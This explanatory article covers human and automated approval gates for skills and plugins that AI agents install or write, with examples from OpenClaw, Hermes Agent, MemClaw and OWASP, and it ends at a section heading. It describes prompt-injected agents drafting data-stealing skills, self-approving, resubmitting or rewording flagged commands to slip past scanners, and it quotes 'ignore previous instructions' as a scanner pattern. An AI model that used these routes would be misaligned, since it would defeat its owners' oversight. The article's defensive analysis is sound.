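# Holding an AI agent's new skills and plugins for human approval

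## How agents add to their own abilities, and where a gate can stand

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a shell, files, a browser or email. Most agent programs can take on new abilities after installation, usually as skills. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, that the agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Self-extension is when the agent itself installs or writes the new ability. An approval gate is a check on whether a new ability may become active. The decision may come from a person, a program that inspects files, or a rule that an administrator set in advance.

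Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) counts several dozen products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Marketplaces, the public or company catalogues from which people install skills and plugins, now list hundreds of thousands of packages. The major community marketplaces require no security review before publication, so most of the checking is left to whoever installs a package.

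### How a skill takes effect

SKILL.md has a short header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, but a skill needs only this one text file, and its author doesn't need to know how to program.

The agent loads all this in stages because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. At the start of every session, it loads each skill's name and description, which together take up 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments), according to *How to add skills support to your agent*, the Agent Skills standard's guide for developers. It loads the full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, only when the model judges that the skill fits the task.

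Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes an example involving a PDF form. At startup, the model has one line about a PDF skill, alongside lines for its other skills. When the user asks for help with a form, the description seems to match, so the model reads the skill's SKILL.md with a shell command. That file points to forms.md, which the model also reads because the task involves a form. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The agent can run the script without reading its code, and receives only the output.

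The model chooses a skill by its description, and a person deciding whether to install it may read little else, but nothing in the format checks that the skill's instructions keep to that description. A skill also has no permissions of its own to grant or withhold, so the agent follows the instructions with whatever powers it already has. Li and colleagues describe this with two sets, where A is every action open to the agent and D is the smaller set of actions that the skill declares. The user approves D based on the description, but the approval in effect covers A, and everything in A outside D stays open to every installed skill.

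Skill authors can narrow D with an optional field called allowed-tools, but the standard doesn't require programs to enforce it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. The size of A also varies with where the skill runs. On Anthropic's cloud interface, a skill runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. In Claude Code, the same skill can run with the user's full privileges on the local machine, unless the user has turned on isolation.

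### Plugins and MCP servers

A plugin is an installable package that adds code, tools, hooks or skills to an agent program. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes a Claude Code plugin as a folder that can bundle several skills with hooks and MCP servers. Hooks are commands that the program runs at fixed moments, such as after every file edit. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The model calls these tools with parameters of specified types, whereas a skill gives it free prose to interpret.

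*Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) distinguishes these additions by what starts them. The model selects a skill by its description, or the user calls it by name. The model also decides when to call an MCP tool, but the program runs a hook on every matching event, without the model choosing to. A plugin with hooks is therefore the most consequential addition to approve, because its hooks and servers run with the user's privileges in every session where it is enabled, even if nobody uses its skills. A skill made only of prose does nothing until the model or user starts it, but it is harder to check in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes typed tools as verifiable before use, because a schema specifies what they accept, and skills as only partly verifiable.

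OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023 and shut down in April 2024, were a different product under the same name. They ran on their providers' servers, and each had to pass automated and human checks before it appeared in the store.

### Three routes, and who decides on each

Agents most familiarly gain skills and plugins from a marketplace, where a person usually decides what to install. In Hermes Agent, a program from the AI company Nous Research, a web link opens a dialog that shows where the skill comes from and where it will go. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, choosing Cancel leaves everything unchanged. Claude Code lets an employer decide instead, by blocking whole marketplaces or forcing plugins onto staff machines. OpenClaw, an agent program with a public marketplace called ClawHub, lets the operator set an install policy. If the policy returns a warning, a person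 at the terminal must type the skill's name to go ahead. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* states that automatic installs cannot give this acknowledgement themselves.

An agent can install new skills itself. The skills.sh entry for *add-skill* (2026), in a directory run by the software company Vercel, describes a skill for downloading other skills from GitHub into the agent's own skills folder. The security firm Snyk rated it a medium risk, partly because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. Some plugins need no install step. Anthropic lets developers keep a plugin in Claude Code's skills folder, and it loads at the next session.

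An agent can also write a skill from its own experience. In 2025 Anthropic described this as a hope for the future, and OpenClaw and Hermes Agent now do it by default. In the current version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves a procedure after hard multi-step work. After ten model iterations in a conversation, a background process also reviews it for anything else worth saving. Hermes Agent instructs its model to create a skill when it has worked out a reusable method, including when it has found a way past errors or the user has corrected it. In both products, the agent decides whether to add a skill unless the user turns on a setting that holds the new text as a draft. In OpenClaw, this setting covers only the background reviews. Earlier versions of *Skill Workshop* kept every agent-written skill as an inactive proposal until someone applied it.

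Research systems also have gates on this route, mostly automatic ones. In the general scheme Badhe and colleagues describe, a discovery step turns records of past runs into candidate skills, and a candidate joins the library only if it passes a check. The check varies widely among the 19 systems they compare. Voyager runs unit tests, AutoSkill uses a language model's judgement, and Skill0 has no check. Passing a unit test shows that a skill works, but not that the agent's owner would want it.

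The remaining route is through a code repository, which can carry its own skills that an agent may pick up when it starts work there. By a convention that the Agent Skills guide calls universal, a repository's skill overrides a skill of the same name in the user's own collection, so a cloned project could replace the user's "deploy" procedure with its own. The guide therefore suggests loading such skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Hermes Agent, for example, reports how many skills it found and leaves them unloaded until the user runs a trust command. The user makes this decision once, about the repository, and any later update may bring new skill text from the people who can change it.

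### Where a gate can stand

Whichever route it takes, an addition passes through roughly the same stages, and a gate can stand at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What a gate can examine there |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched | The program downloads the files, or the agent writes them | The source, the publisher, earlier scan results |
| Stored | The files reach the disk | The complete files |
| Activated | The name and description join the list that the model receives | The files, plus the user's settings and trust decisions |
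| Loaded | The model reads the instructions | The files, plus the task at hand |
| Used | The agent acts on the instructions and runs scripts | Each action, as it comes |

(The Agent Skills standard uses "activation" for the loading step. Here an active skill is one that the agent can select.)

OpenClaw's gate comes before the download. It checks the trust record of a community skill's release on ClawHub and refuses releases that the marketplace has marked as malicious. Hermes Agent first downloads the complete bundle into a separate folder, then runs a scanner over it. A scanner is software that inspects a skill using fixed patterns, a language model or a test run, and reports what it finds. Its verdict is an overall grade, such as safe, caution or dangerous. Hermes Agent also assigns each source a trust level, independent of the scanner's findings, and stores a fingerprint of the files,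 which is a cryptographic hash that changes when any file changes.

Cisco's *Admission gate*, part of the agent security product DefenseClaw, watches the disk for new skill and plugin folders. Once a folder's contents have stopped changing for a short while, the gate checks its block and allow lists, runs a scanner and applies a written policy to the result. Because it reacts to folders rather than install commands, it should also catch skills that somebody copied in by hand. However, the files are already in place when the check begins.

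In both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a newly installed skill takes effect in a new session, which gives a gate time to act before activation. A gate at this stage can leave the skill off the list of those available to the model. The Agent Skills guide recommends doing this for skills the user has disabled or may not access, so that the model doesn't waste turns trying to load them. At the loading stage, a program that provides instructions through a dedicated tool can ask the user for consent each time. During use, a Claude Code hook can inspect each tool call just before it runs and stop it if necessary.

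An early gate requires only one approval, but the reviewer has only the skill's files to judge. Li and colleagues observe that reading a skill does not reveal every behaviour it will produce across all the requests users might make. A late gate lets the reviewer judge real actions, but it causes more interruptions. The Agent Skills guide advises developers to pre-approve reading from skill folders, because otherwise each bundled file triggers another permission dialog. Reducing these interruptions for convenience moves decisions towards the start of the skill's life, when there is less evidence to decide on.

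### Allow, quarantine, block

A gate can make an addition active (allow), hold it inactive until someone decides (quarantine), or refuse it (block).

A warning can hold a skill in one product and let it run in another. OpenClaw's install policy returns allow, warn or block, and a warning stops the installation until a person confirms, so it is equivalent to quarantine. DefenseClaw records a warning but doesn't stop the skill, so a warning there is equivalent to allowing it.

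The meaning of "quarantine" varies even more. Hermes Agent uses the word for the folder where downloads wait to be scanned. In earlier versions of OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, it was a state for drafts that somebody had set aside, for example with a note that they needed a security review. Quarantined drafts could not go live directly, because only pending drafts could. DefenseClaw uses the word for an action on a skill's files after the policy has rejected the skill. Hermes Agent also uses it for skills that come with a repository. If the scanner judges such a skill dangerous, the program removes it from the model's list and refuses to load it, but leaves its files in place and scans them again when their content changes.

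None of the four quite means holding a skill inactive until someone decides. The features that come closest are called staged writes in Hermes Agent and drafts in the current OpenClaw. From here on, "quarantine" means a hold that awaits a decision.

### Why a new skill needs more care than a single action

A user can ignore a bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent works from then on, as the post that introduced OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* points out. Li and colleagues note that once a skill is approved, the standard requires no new approval when a later session invokes it. A skill that can write to the disk can also edit files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, from which agents read standing instructions at startup. Such an edit changes the agent's behaviour even in sessions where nobody uses the skill, and deleting the skill would not reverse it.

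A single action, such as a command that wipes a disk, can still do more harm than a skill that sorts email badly. A skill is also a file, so someone can find, read and remove it. A bad skill is a problem mainly because the agent uses it repeatedly, often without anyone looking.

People who build and study these systems favor four different approaches. Some want a person to approve every new skill. Others would use a risk score to decide most cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. A third group would let the agent's changes apply at once, as long as the user can undo them. A fourth would limit what a skill can do while it runs, because they think the package is the wrong thing to approve.

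Much of the disagreement is about facts. Letting a scanner's score decide makes sense only if scanners can tell harmful skills from useful ones without flagging many harmless ones. Whether people should approve every skill depends on how well they review and how much the delays hold up work. Approval at installation offers less protection if what runs later differs from what was approved.

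## The view that a person should approve every new skill

The case for asking a person is that a saved skill changes what the agent does later. In the post that introduced Skill Workshop, OpenClaw argued that once a lesson becomes reusable, the program "should show you the draft before it changes future runs." This lets the person who will live with the new behaviour see it while it is still easy to change.

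Human approval is meant to catch incomplete skills as well as harmful ones. In OpenClaw's example, a user asks the agent to make a weekly inbox routine reusable. The agent drafts a skill, and before accepting it, the user asks for a rule about VIP senders and a clearer dry-run step. The first draft was not dangerous, but only someone who knew the inbox would notice what was missing. According to OpenClaw, generated drafts are often almost right but lack a step or need a safer fallback.

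Destefanis advises reading all of a stranger's skill before using it, including the instructions, scripts, reference files and any web addresses. The reader should check each part against the skill's stated purpose, especially if the skill can read local files, call tools or send data out. Web addresses are the weak point, because the page at an address can change after the reader approves the skill.

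Destefanis also explains that this reading matters so much because no tool checks a skill the way a compiler catches many mistakes in ordinary code before it runs. The agent may never select a badly written skill, or may select it and then ignore it, often with no visible error. A person reading a draft can spot an instruction that doesn't belong, but will find it harder to tell whether the skill works, which Destefanis judges by how often it passes over several test runs.

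### A draft's path through Skill Workshop

Skill Workshop, as OpenClaw documented it in June 2026, put this view into practice, but only for skills in the agent's workspace, the folder where the agent works. Marketplace skills and plugins went through other checks.

Suppose the user asks for a skill called morning-catchup that runs the Monday inbox routine. The agent calls a dedicated tool, which scans the draft and saves it as PROPOSAL.md instead of SKILL.md so that the agent doesn't load it. The draft's header includes a status, a version and a date, which the program removes when it writes the live file.

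A draft can include up to 64 support files, such as templates and scripts, in five permitted folders. The program refuses executable files, hidden paths and paths that lead outside the skill. It accepts scripts saved as plain text, so the reviewer may still have code to read.

Each draft is in one of five states:

| State | How a draft gets there | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Someone creates or revises it | Revise, apply, reject or quarantine |
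| Applied | Someone applies it | The skill is live, and a change needs a new proposal |
| Rejected | Someone turns it down | Nothing further |
| Quarantined | Someone sets it aside, for example for a security review | Nothing further |
| Stale | The live skill changed while the draft waited | The agent redoes the change against the current text |

The stale state protects edits that people make while a proposal awaits approval. Suppose that on Monday the agent proposes changing an existing trip-planning skill so that it also checks seat maps. The proposal records the live skill's fingerprint that day. If the owner edits the skill by hand on Tuesday, the fingerprints no longer match and the proposal becomes stale. Without this check, approving the proposal on Wednesday could wipe out Tuesday's edit. Creating a new skill fails if the workspace already has a skill of that name.

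When someone applies a draft, the program scans it again, saves the data needed to restore the old state, and only then writes the live files. The repeat scan makes sense because a draft may have waited for weeks, and the scanner's rules may have improved since.

A scanner can let through a skill that its owner might refuse. According to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, which describes the feature as of September 2026, only critical findings stop a skill from being written, while warnings stay visible. In an earlier, experimental version, described in OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, the scanner treated text telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions as critical, but gave only a warning for a command that deletes whole folders. An owner might well accept that command in a skill that clears out temporary files and refuse it in one that sorts photographs. If the owner had turned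 on automatic writes, the draft could have gone live without anyone reading the warning.

OpenClaw capped the drafts waiting in a workspace at 50 by default. The experimental version kept the newest drafts up to the cap, so older ones could drop out before anyone had read them. In the current version, background reviews save nothing new while 50 drafts are waiting. An owner who neglects the queue therefore loses lessons in either version. The June cap also counted quarantined drafts, and none of the documented actions moved a draft out of quarantine, so a cautious owner would slowly have used up the space.

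By default, the June version showed the user an approval prompt when the agent itself tried to apply, reject or quarantine a draft. The prompt has a time limit because the agent's call to the tool can't stay open indefinitely. OpenClaw explained in July that if nobody answers in time, the action doesn't run and the draft stays pending and unchanged. If silence counted as consent, an agent could get a skill approved by asking while the user was away. The user can decide later in the interface or at the command line.

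### The same idea in Hermes Agent and MemClaw

Nous Research suggests turning on write_approval, Hermes Agent's optional approval setting, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for users who want to watch what the agent is teaching itself.

With the setting on, the program holds for approval every change the agent tries to make through its skill tool, whether the change comes from the conversation or a background review. This includes deletions and edits to support files. Held changes survive a restart. The user can list them with one-line summaries, see a diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new text) for each, and approve or reject them one at a time. The approve and reject commands also accept "all", so a user can approve every held change at once without reading any of them.

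Nous Research stages the changes because it considers a SKILL.md too large to review during a conversation. Chat apps also cut the diff short, so anyone approving from a phone may see only the start of it. The scanner for agent-written skills is a separate setting, so a user who turns on only approval reviews drafts without scan results.

MemClaw's *Skills Inbox* describes a queue of draft skills for a whole fleet of agents. Some drafts come from single agents, and others come from a process called Forge, which searches the fleet's records for repeated patterns of work and turns them into candidate skills. No agent receives a skill until an administrator approves it.

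The administrator can approve, edit, reject, quarantine or defer a draft. Approval triggers a new scan, and the skill goes live only if that scan is clean. Editing also triggers a new scan, but the draft stays in the queue for another decision. Rejection starts a cooling-off period so that Forge doesn't immediately propose the same thing again. Deferral moves the draft down the queue. The administrator can only reject a quarantined draft, so anyone who wants a corrected version has to publish it again or wait for Forge to propose a clean one.

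In both MemClaw and OpenClaw, the person can refuse a draft that the scanner has passed but can't release one that it has blocked. The person adds judgement about whether a harmless-looking skill is correct, useful and wanted.

When MemClaw's auto_promote_clean setting is on, Forge candidates with clean scans go live without anyone seeing them, and the inbox holds only warnings, edits and skills that agents submitted directly. Treating Forge candidates differently from direct submissions makes some sense, because a candidate drawn from the work of several agents has more support than one agent's idea. But a routine can be common across a fleet and still be wrong, and a scan for dangerous content is unlikely to detect that.

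### Why the requester must not release the skill

Requiring a person's approval for a new skill protects little if the agent that proposes the skill can also approve it. For example, an agent might follow instructions hidden in an email and draft a skill that copies invoices to an outside address. If the agent can then apply the draft with its own tool call, the draft stage only adds one step to the attack.

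OpenClaw's June prompt required a person's approval between those two calls. By mid-July, OpenClaw had turned the prompt off by default, and OpenClaw's *Chat* gives the same default for September. Users could still review a draft and say "use it", but its release then depended on the model understanding the conversation correctly. An agent manipulated by a malicious email could call the same action when no user had approved the draft. In July, the background process that reviewed finished work could still draft a skill but not apply it, whatever the approval setting.

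An agent can also get around an approver by repeating its request. If it can resubmit a rejected draft every hour, a single careless approval is enough to let the skill through. MemClaw addresses this with a cooling-off period for the skills that Forge proposes. OpenClaw relies on an instruction telling agents not to keep retrying an expired request.

Systems usually separate the powers of people and client programs with permission scopes, which are labels on a login that determine which requests the server will accept. PraisonAI's *gateway operator scopes* gives an example from another agent framework, though it covers approvals of tool use, not skills. An operator with the read and write scopes can reply to users but can't approve anything, while an on-call reviewer with the read and approvals scopes can approve requests without controlling the message channels. If someone without the approvals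 scope tries to approve something, the server refuses and names the missing scope. PraisonAI warns that granting the approvals scope amounts to letting someone run commands remotely.

OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists separate scopes for reading, writing, administration and approvals, but the approvals scope covers commands and plugins, not skills. In the June version of Skill Workshop, creating a draft skill and applying one through the server both required the administrator scope, so an owner couldn't let a client program propose skills without also letting it apply them.

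The scopes do protect the gate in other ways:

- A client that may only send messages can't use a chat command to change the saved settings, which include whether the approval prompt appears.
- Someone approving a new device can't give it operator scopes that they don't hold themselves.
- A known device that asks for wider access has to wait for a new approval.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the server. On some of OpenClaw's interfaces, a client that logs in with the shared password receives the full default set of scopes even if it asked for fewer. PraisonAI has a setting, meant only for development, that gives every scope to any connection from the same machine. With that setting on, an agent with a shell on the machine could approve its own requests. OpenClaw describes its scopes as a guardrail among parties that already trust each other, and recommends separate servers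 under separate system accounts for parties that don't.

An agent that can write to the skills folder could in principle bypass approval even more simply, by putting a finished SKILL.md there directly. OpenClaw's rules forbid agents to create or change drafts with a shell or an ordinary file editor, but such a rule depends on the agent obeying it. For shared skill folders in Hermes Agent, Nous Research advises using the operating system's file permissions if the skills must stay read-only.

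### What a reviewer needs on the screen

Several of these products ask for a decision on a screen that doesn't include the skill.

| Screen | What it shows | Where the full text is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's approval prompt | The draft's ID, target skill, description, number of support files and size | In the Skill Workshop interface or at the command line |
| Nous Research's list of staged changes | A one-line gist of each change | In the diff, which chat apps cut short |
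| MemClaw's review card | Name, description, summary, source, scan results, supporting evidence and a hash of the content | Not among the card's listed fields |

MemClaw's card is meant to let a reviewer decide without leaving the queue. The card is enough to reject a duplicate or a draft with bad scan results, but a reviewer who approves a draft from the card alone is mostly approving the summary. OpenClaw's prompt has the same weakness, because its description can be at most 160 bytes long, while the instructions it describes can run to 40,000 bytes by default.

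A reviewer needs the skill's text itself and, for a change to an existing skill, a comparison with the live version. The comparison has to include the header, because changing one line of the description there could make a rarely used procedure run every day. OpenClaw's September interface marks additions and removals in the instructions when it compares saved versions of an installed skill, but it leaves out the header and the support files, so a change to the description or a script would not appear.

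Support files matter for the same reason. OpenClaw's original board view let the owner preview them beside the draft. OpenClaw also had a quicker view, called Today, which showed one draft at a time with buttons labelled "Use it", "Tweak it" and "Skip". The Today view suits a skill that is a short checklist better than one with a dozen scripts.

Knowing where a draft came from also helps. MemClaw's card shows how many agents a Forge candidate draws on, the period it covers and the records behind it, so the administrator can tell a steady pattern from one unusual day. OpenClaw lets whoever creates a draft attach a goal and evidence as free text. When an agent makes the request, that text is its own account, and a manipulated agent could write a plausible one.

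Scan results are most useful when they point to a place in the files, because the user can go there and judge the finding. That is much harder with only a count of warnings. For marketplace installs, Nous Research offers an optional second scan that prints each finding with its file and line before the user confirms. Anything that looks like a real password or key appears in red.

A skill's popularity is a poorer guide to its safety than its text. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends that marketplaces display a skill's install count, scan status and publisher's trust level. But it also reports that five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware at the height of an attack early that year. Those download counts would have reassured a reviewer who hadn't read the skills' text.

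Even a careful reviewer can't see all the text in some files. OWASP describes malicious instructions that attackers hid with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but still reach the model. A review screen therefore has to reveal these characters or refuse files that contain them.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In its June 2026 draft, it recommends that companies use an approval workflow for every skill installation and "treat skills as software requiring security review". It also wants a person to approve every update to an installed skill. Its reason is that a single command can usually install a skill without alerting the security team.

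OWASP also recommends keeping an inventory that lists each skill's name, version, fingerprint, installation date, installer and last scan result. Knowing who installed a skill matters when that person leaves, since the skill may otherwise keep running with their credentials. OWASP also wants a formal way to withdraw skills, which approval alone doesn't provide.

However, OWASP puts signatures, scanning and records of origin ahead of human approval as defences against malicious skills and compromised marketplaces, which it rates as critical risks. It rates the lack of company controls as a medium risk. Its advice to individual users is also less strict. It tells them to install from trusted publishers, understand the permissions, and review their installed skills from time to time.

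The draft also proposes a common skill format in which each skill declares a risk tier. One benefit it lists is that companies could apply automated policies instead of reviewing every skill. This is hard to reconcile with an approval workflow for all installations, unless the workflow may sometimes approve a skill without a person.

OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August 2026, according to Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers were among the reviewers. In January of that year, the US government had published a request for information on the security of AI agents. OWASP takes the request as an official acknowledgment that companies have no settled way to govern these agents.

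### Delay and careless approval

Critics of universal approval object that it is slow, because every skill waits until someone has time to read it. If all 50 places in OpenClaw's June queue held instructions of the maximum default size, the owner would have to read two million bytes, or more than 300,000 English words, plus any support files. Real skills are usually far shorter, but an agent can write them much faster than a person can read them. OpenClaw later stopped requiring approval by default.

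The case for approval is much stronger for skills an agent writes itself than for marketplace skills, because the delay is less disruptive. An agent that has just worked out a procedure has usually finished the task already, so its draft can wait a few days for approval. The only loss is that the agent may have to work out the procedure again in the meantime. A user who wants a marketplace skill for their current task has to stop and wait.

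The other objection is that people will approve skills without reading them. Someone who has accepted thirty good drafts in a row has little reason to study the next one, and a button marked "Use it" or a command that approves everything makes it easy to skip the reading. In a fleet such as MemClaw's, one careless approval can send a bad skill to many agents. The approval may also make colleagues less careful, since the record will show that a person checked the skill.

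For its experimental version, OpenClaw compromised on both points. It advised owners to approve each draft at first, and to allow automatic writes only after seeing what kind of skills the agent proposed in that workspace. It advised them to keep approving drafts if the agent handled untrusted web pages or email, if the workspace held sensitive procedures, or if a large team shared the skills. Approval is then partly a trial period for the agent. But a run of good drafts is weak evidence that the agent will write a good one after reading a malicious email, so the exceptions matter more than the length of the trial.

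## The view that a risk score should decide most cases

Supporters of risk scoring want human reviewers to read fewer skills so that they can read each one properly. They would have software inspect each new skill or plugin, let the clearly harmless ones through, refuse the clearly bad ones, and send the rest to a person.

The main argument for this view is that there are too many skills for people to review. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 200,000 marketplace skills would need more than eight years of full-time work, and their authors would have changed many of the skills by then. The argument is strongest for marketplace operators and for companies whose staff and agents add skills every day. It is weaker for a user who adds one skill a month and can read it before installing it.

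Another argument is that people skip the tedious parts of a review. According to the PyPI listing for *skill-guard*, a tool for checking a company's skill collection, skills with dangerous scripts get in "because nobody reviewed the scripts/ directory". This is a tool maker's pitch, not a measurement, but a program does apply the same rules to every skill, however many it checks.

Hermes Agent already works this way for risky shell commands. In the default mode, according to Nous Research's *Security*, a second language model assesses each command that matches a list of dangerous patterns. The model approves the low-risk commands, denies the dangerous ones and leaves the uncertain ones to the user. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the program denies the command. The method needs to be more accurate for skills, because a wrong approval of a skill lasts until somebody notices,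 whereas a wrong approval of a command lets only that command run.

### From files to a verdict

Nous Research publishes the rules of *Skills Guard*, the scanner that Hermes Agent runs on downloaded skills, so readers can follow a score from start to finish. The July 2026 version first checks the skill's folder and reports any skill that has more than 50 files, takes up more than a megabyte, contains a compiled program or has a link leading outside the folder. It then compares every line of the text files with about 120 fixed patterns and searches for the invisible characters that OWASP warns about.

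Each finding has one of four severities, fixed in advance for the pattern that matched:

| Severity | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| Critical | A web request that includes a variable named like a password or key; "ignore previous instructions"; any mention of AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md |
| High | A mention of the user's SSH folder; sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights; an invisible character |
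| Medium | Installing a Python package without fixing its version; scheduling a repeated job; more than 50 files |
| Low | A declared allowed-tools field |

A skill's verdict depends only on its most severe finding. A single critical finding makes the verdict "dangerous", and otherwise a single high finding makes it "caution". A skill with only medium and low findings is rated "safe", however many there are.

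This rule is easy to explain, and it doesn't penalise a long skill for having many trivial findings. But it misses dangers that come from a combination of findings. Suppose a skill tells the agent to clone a code repository and schedule one of its scripts to run every night. Cloning and scheduling are each medium findings, so the skill is rated safe, even though whoever controls the repository could then run new code on the machine each night.

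Severity measures how much damage the matched behaviour could do. It is also easy to mistake for the likelihood that a skill is malicious, but it is little guide to that. For example, most skills for managing a server have a good reason to use sudo.

The scanner also skips some files. It applies its patterns to 23 file types, which include Python and Unix shell scripts but not PowerShell scripts. An author can exempt more files, but not SKILL.md, by adding an ignore file to the skill. Nous Research intended this for release notes and drafts that aren't part of the installed skill. However, the scanning function doesn't check that exempted files stay out of the installation. If they are installed, a malicious author could exempt a harmful script.

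### Fixed patterns, language models and test runs

Fixed patterns run quickly, take little compute, and give the same result every time. They can also show the reviewer the exact line that matched. But they match wording without regard to meaning. One critical pattern in Skills Guard looks for the word "host" followed by a dollar sign later in the line, because attackers can smuggle data out through network name lookups. The sentence "The host charges $20 a month" would match it and cause the whole skill to be rated dangerous. The scanner on agentskill.sh, another skill catalogue, reported medium-severity findings for several lines of documentation that only named a folder in the user's home directory.

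Developers can refine such patterns as false alarms come up. Nous Research changed its pattern for commands that read a secrets file so that it no longer flags commands that write one, because a setup guide may tell users to save their own keys. It also reduced the allowed-tools field to a low-severity finding, since harmless skills routinely declare it. Each exception makes the scanner more usable but also gives attackers another harmless-looking form to copy.

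A language model can compare what a skill does with what it claims to do, and ClawHub has a reviewer of this kind called ClawScan. In ClawHub's *Hermes Agent* (2026) review, gpt-5-mini rated a skill benign with high confidence. The skill creates a local memory folder and, after asking the user, adds text to the workspace's standing instructions. ClawHub advises users to back up AGENTS.md first, so the skill presumably names that file, in which case Skills Guard would rate it dangerous.

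The fixed pattern reflects a real concern, since such edits remain after the skill is removed. The model's verdict reflects that the skill asks before making them, which a pattern that matches only the file's name cannot detect. Holding this skill for the user to decide would be better than either outcome, since the user could read the added lines in a minute.

One weakness of model reviews is that the model reads text an attacker may have written, sometimes to influence the review. Another is that its conclusions can be hard to reconcile. ClawHub's *hermes agent skill* (2026) review found version 1.0.3 of a task-routing skill benign, with high confidence. ClawHub's *hermes agent skill* audit includes a high-severity finding, with 93% confidence, that the skill's documentation understates what the skill does with data from users' conversations. The audit may concern a different version, so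 the model may not have contradicted itself. Even so, a user who saw only the review would get a very different impression of the skill from a user who saw only the audit.

Marketplaces often run several methods side by side. ClawHub's *Agent Guardrails* listing, for a skill that installs checks in a code project, shows how far their results can diverge:

- The fixed-pattern scan reports a critical finding, because the skill can run shell commands.
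- VirusTotal, a service that submits files to many antivirus products, reports that all 66 consider the skill clean.
- ClawScan finds that the skill appears to do what it claims, but that it makes lasting changes to Git and to the agent's behaviour, so users should review its scripts first.

These results can all be correct, because the antivirus products look for malware, the pattern scan detects a capability, and the model compares behaviour with the description. Combining them into one number would hide ClawScan's explanation of what to look at, which is the most useful part.

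A test run supplies another kind of evidence. The tester runs the skill in a sandbox, perhaps with fake passwords planted in it, and records which files the skill opens and which addresses it contacts. This can expose a script whose author has disguised the code. But the result covers only the requests the tester tried, and a malicious skill can wait to act until a certain date or until it finds signs of a real user. The makers of skill-guard also warn that a skill can pass every test in isolation and fail when the agent has 25 others loaded. ClawScan doesn't run skills, so a benign label on ClawHub rests mostly on reading them.

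ClawHub sorts skills into benign, suspicious and malicious. OpenClaw refuses to install the malicious ones, and the suspicious ones carry a visible flag. The suspicious group can include useful software. ClawHub flagged a security scanner that reads SSH keys and environment variables, even though its reviewer found that access proportionate for a scanner. One objection was that the skill's listing hadn't declared these paths. Similarly, OpenClaw's *AgentGuard* audit describes a security tool as apparently legitimate but asks users to review its broad access before installing it. Defensive tools have to read the same sensitive data that a thief would look for, so a person reviewing suspicious skills will see many that are powerful but legitimate, and will need to know what each one is for.

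### Adding the source's trust level

A scanner's verdict need not settle the matter alone. Hermes Agent combines it with a trust level for the skill's source, using a small table in Nous Research's code:

| Source | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in (comes with Hermes Agent) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted (four named repositories) | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Community (everything else) | Allow | Block | Block |
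| Written by the agent | Allow | Allow | Ask |

For example, a skill called server-backup copies files with sudo and uses the connection settings in the user's SSH folder. Sudo and the SSH folder each produce a high finding, but none is critical, so the verdict is caution.

Hermes Agent allows the server-backup skill if it comes from Anthropic's skill repository or if the agent wrote it after a successful backup, but blocks the same text if it comes from a stranger's repository. If the skill ships with the program, the scanner never inspects it.

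For the community copy, the user can read the skill and then override the block with the --force option. The block therefore works much like a hold, except that nothing waits in a queue. According to the vendor MolTrust, Hermes Agent deletes the blocked copy and logs the event, so the user has to start the installation again. The user cannot override a dangerous verdict on a community or trusted skill.

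The trusted repositories belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. A skill's trust level depends on its repository, so one of Anthropic's skills keeps its level when the user finds it through skills.sh. Because an attacker can choose a name that resembles a trusted one, the code accepts only an exact match or a path inside the trusted repository. A lookalike such as "anthropics/skills-extra" counts as community.

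MolTrust objects that this list doesn't scale, because what matters is how a skill earns its trust level. Nous Research explains that a company that wants its repository on the list has to get a change accepted into Hermes Agent's own code. A careful but unknown author has little chance of that. Still, a short fixed list is much harder to manipulate than download counts, which attackers had exploited on ClawHub. But the list also makes the four repositories more attractive targets, because any skill that gets into one of them receives the more lenient treatment.

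The row for agent-written skills is the most debatable. Nous Research turned this scan off by default, so Hermes Agent normally saves even a dangerous draft without scanning it. Nous Research says the scanner raised too many false alarms, because real work often involves the SSH folder or the name of an API key.

Even with the scan turned on, it isn't clear whether "ask" means asking a person. A comment beside the table in the July code describes an error that goes to the agent, which can then try again without the flagged content. The Nous Research configuration guide describes a prompt that shows the user the scanner's reasons, and the agent gets an error only if the user refuses. The comment and the guide may describe different versions.

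An honest agent that receives an error can remove a risky command it didn't need, but an agent acting on a malicious email can learn from the same error to reword the command. No person has then decided whether the command should run, even though the table contains the word "ask".

The developers at azlabs built their own scanner from Hermes Agent's pattern library but reached the opposite view of agent-written skills. They give these skills the highest scrutiny and block any with a high or critical finding. Every generated skill also appears in a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews. Their scanner would block server-backup if it graded the skill as Hermes Agent's does.

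Hermes Agent's leniency makes sense if the agent acts for a user who has already given it shell access, because the agent could run the backup command without saving a skill. But a saved skill may remain after the bad influence that led the agent to write it is gone, so azlabs' stricter treatment is the better default for an agent that reads web pages or email from strangers.

### The order of checks in DefenseClaw

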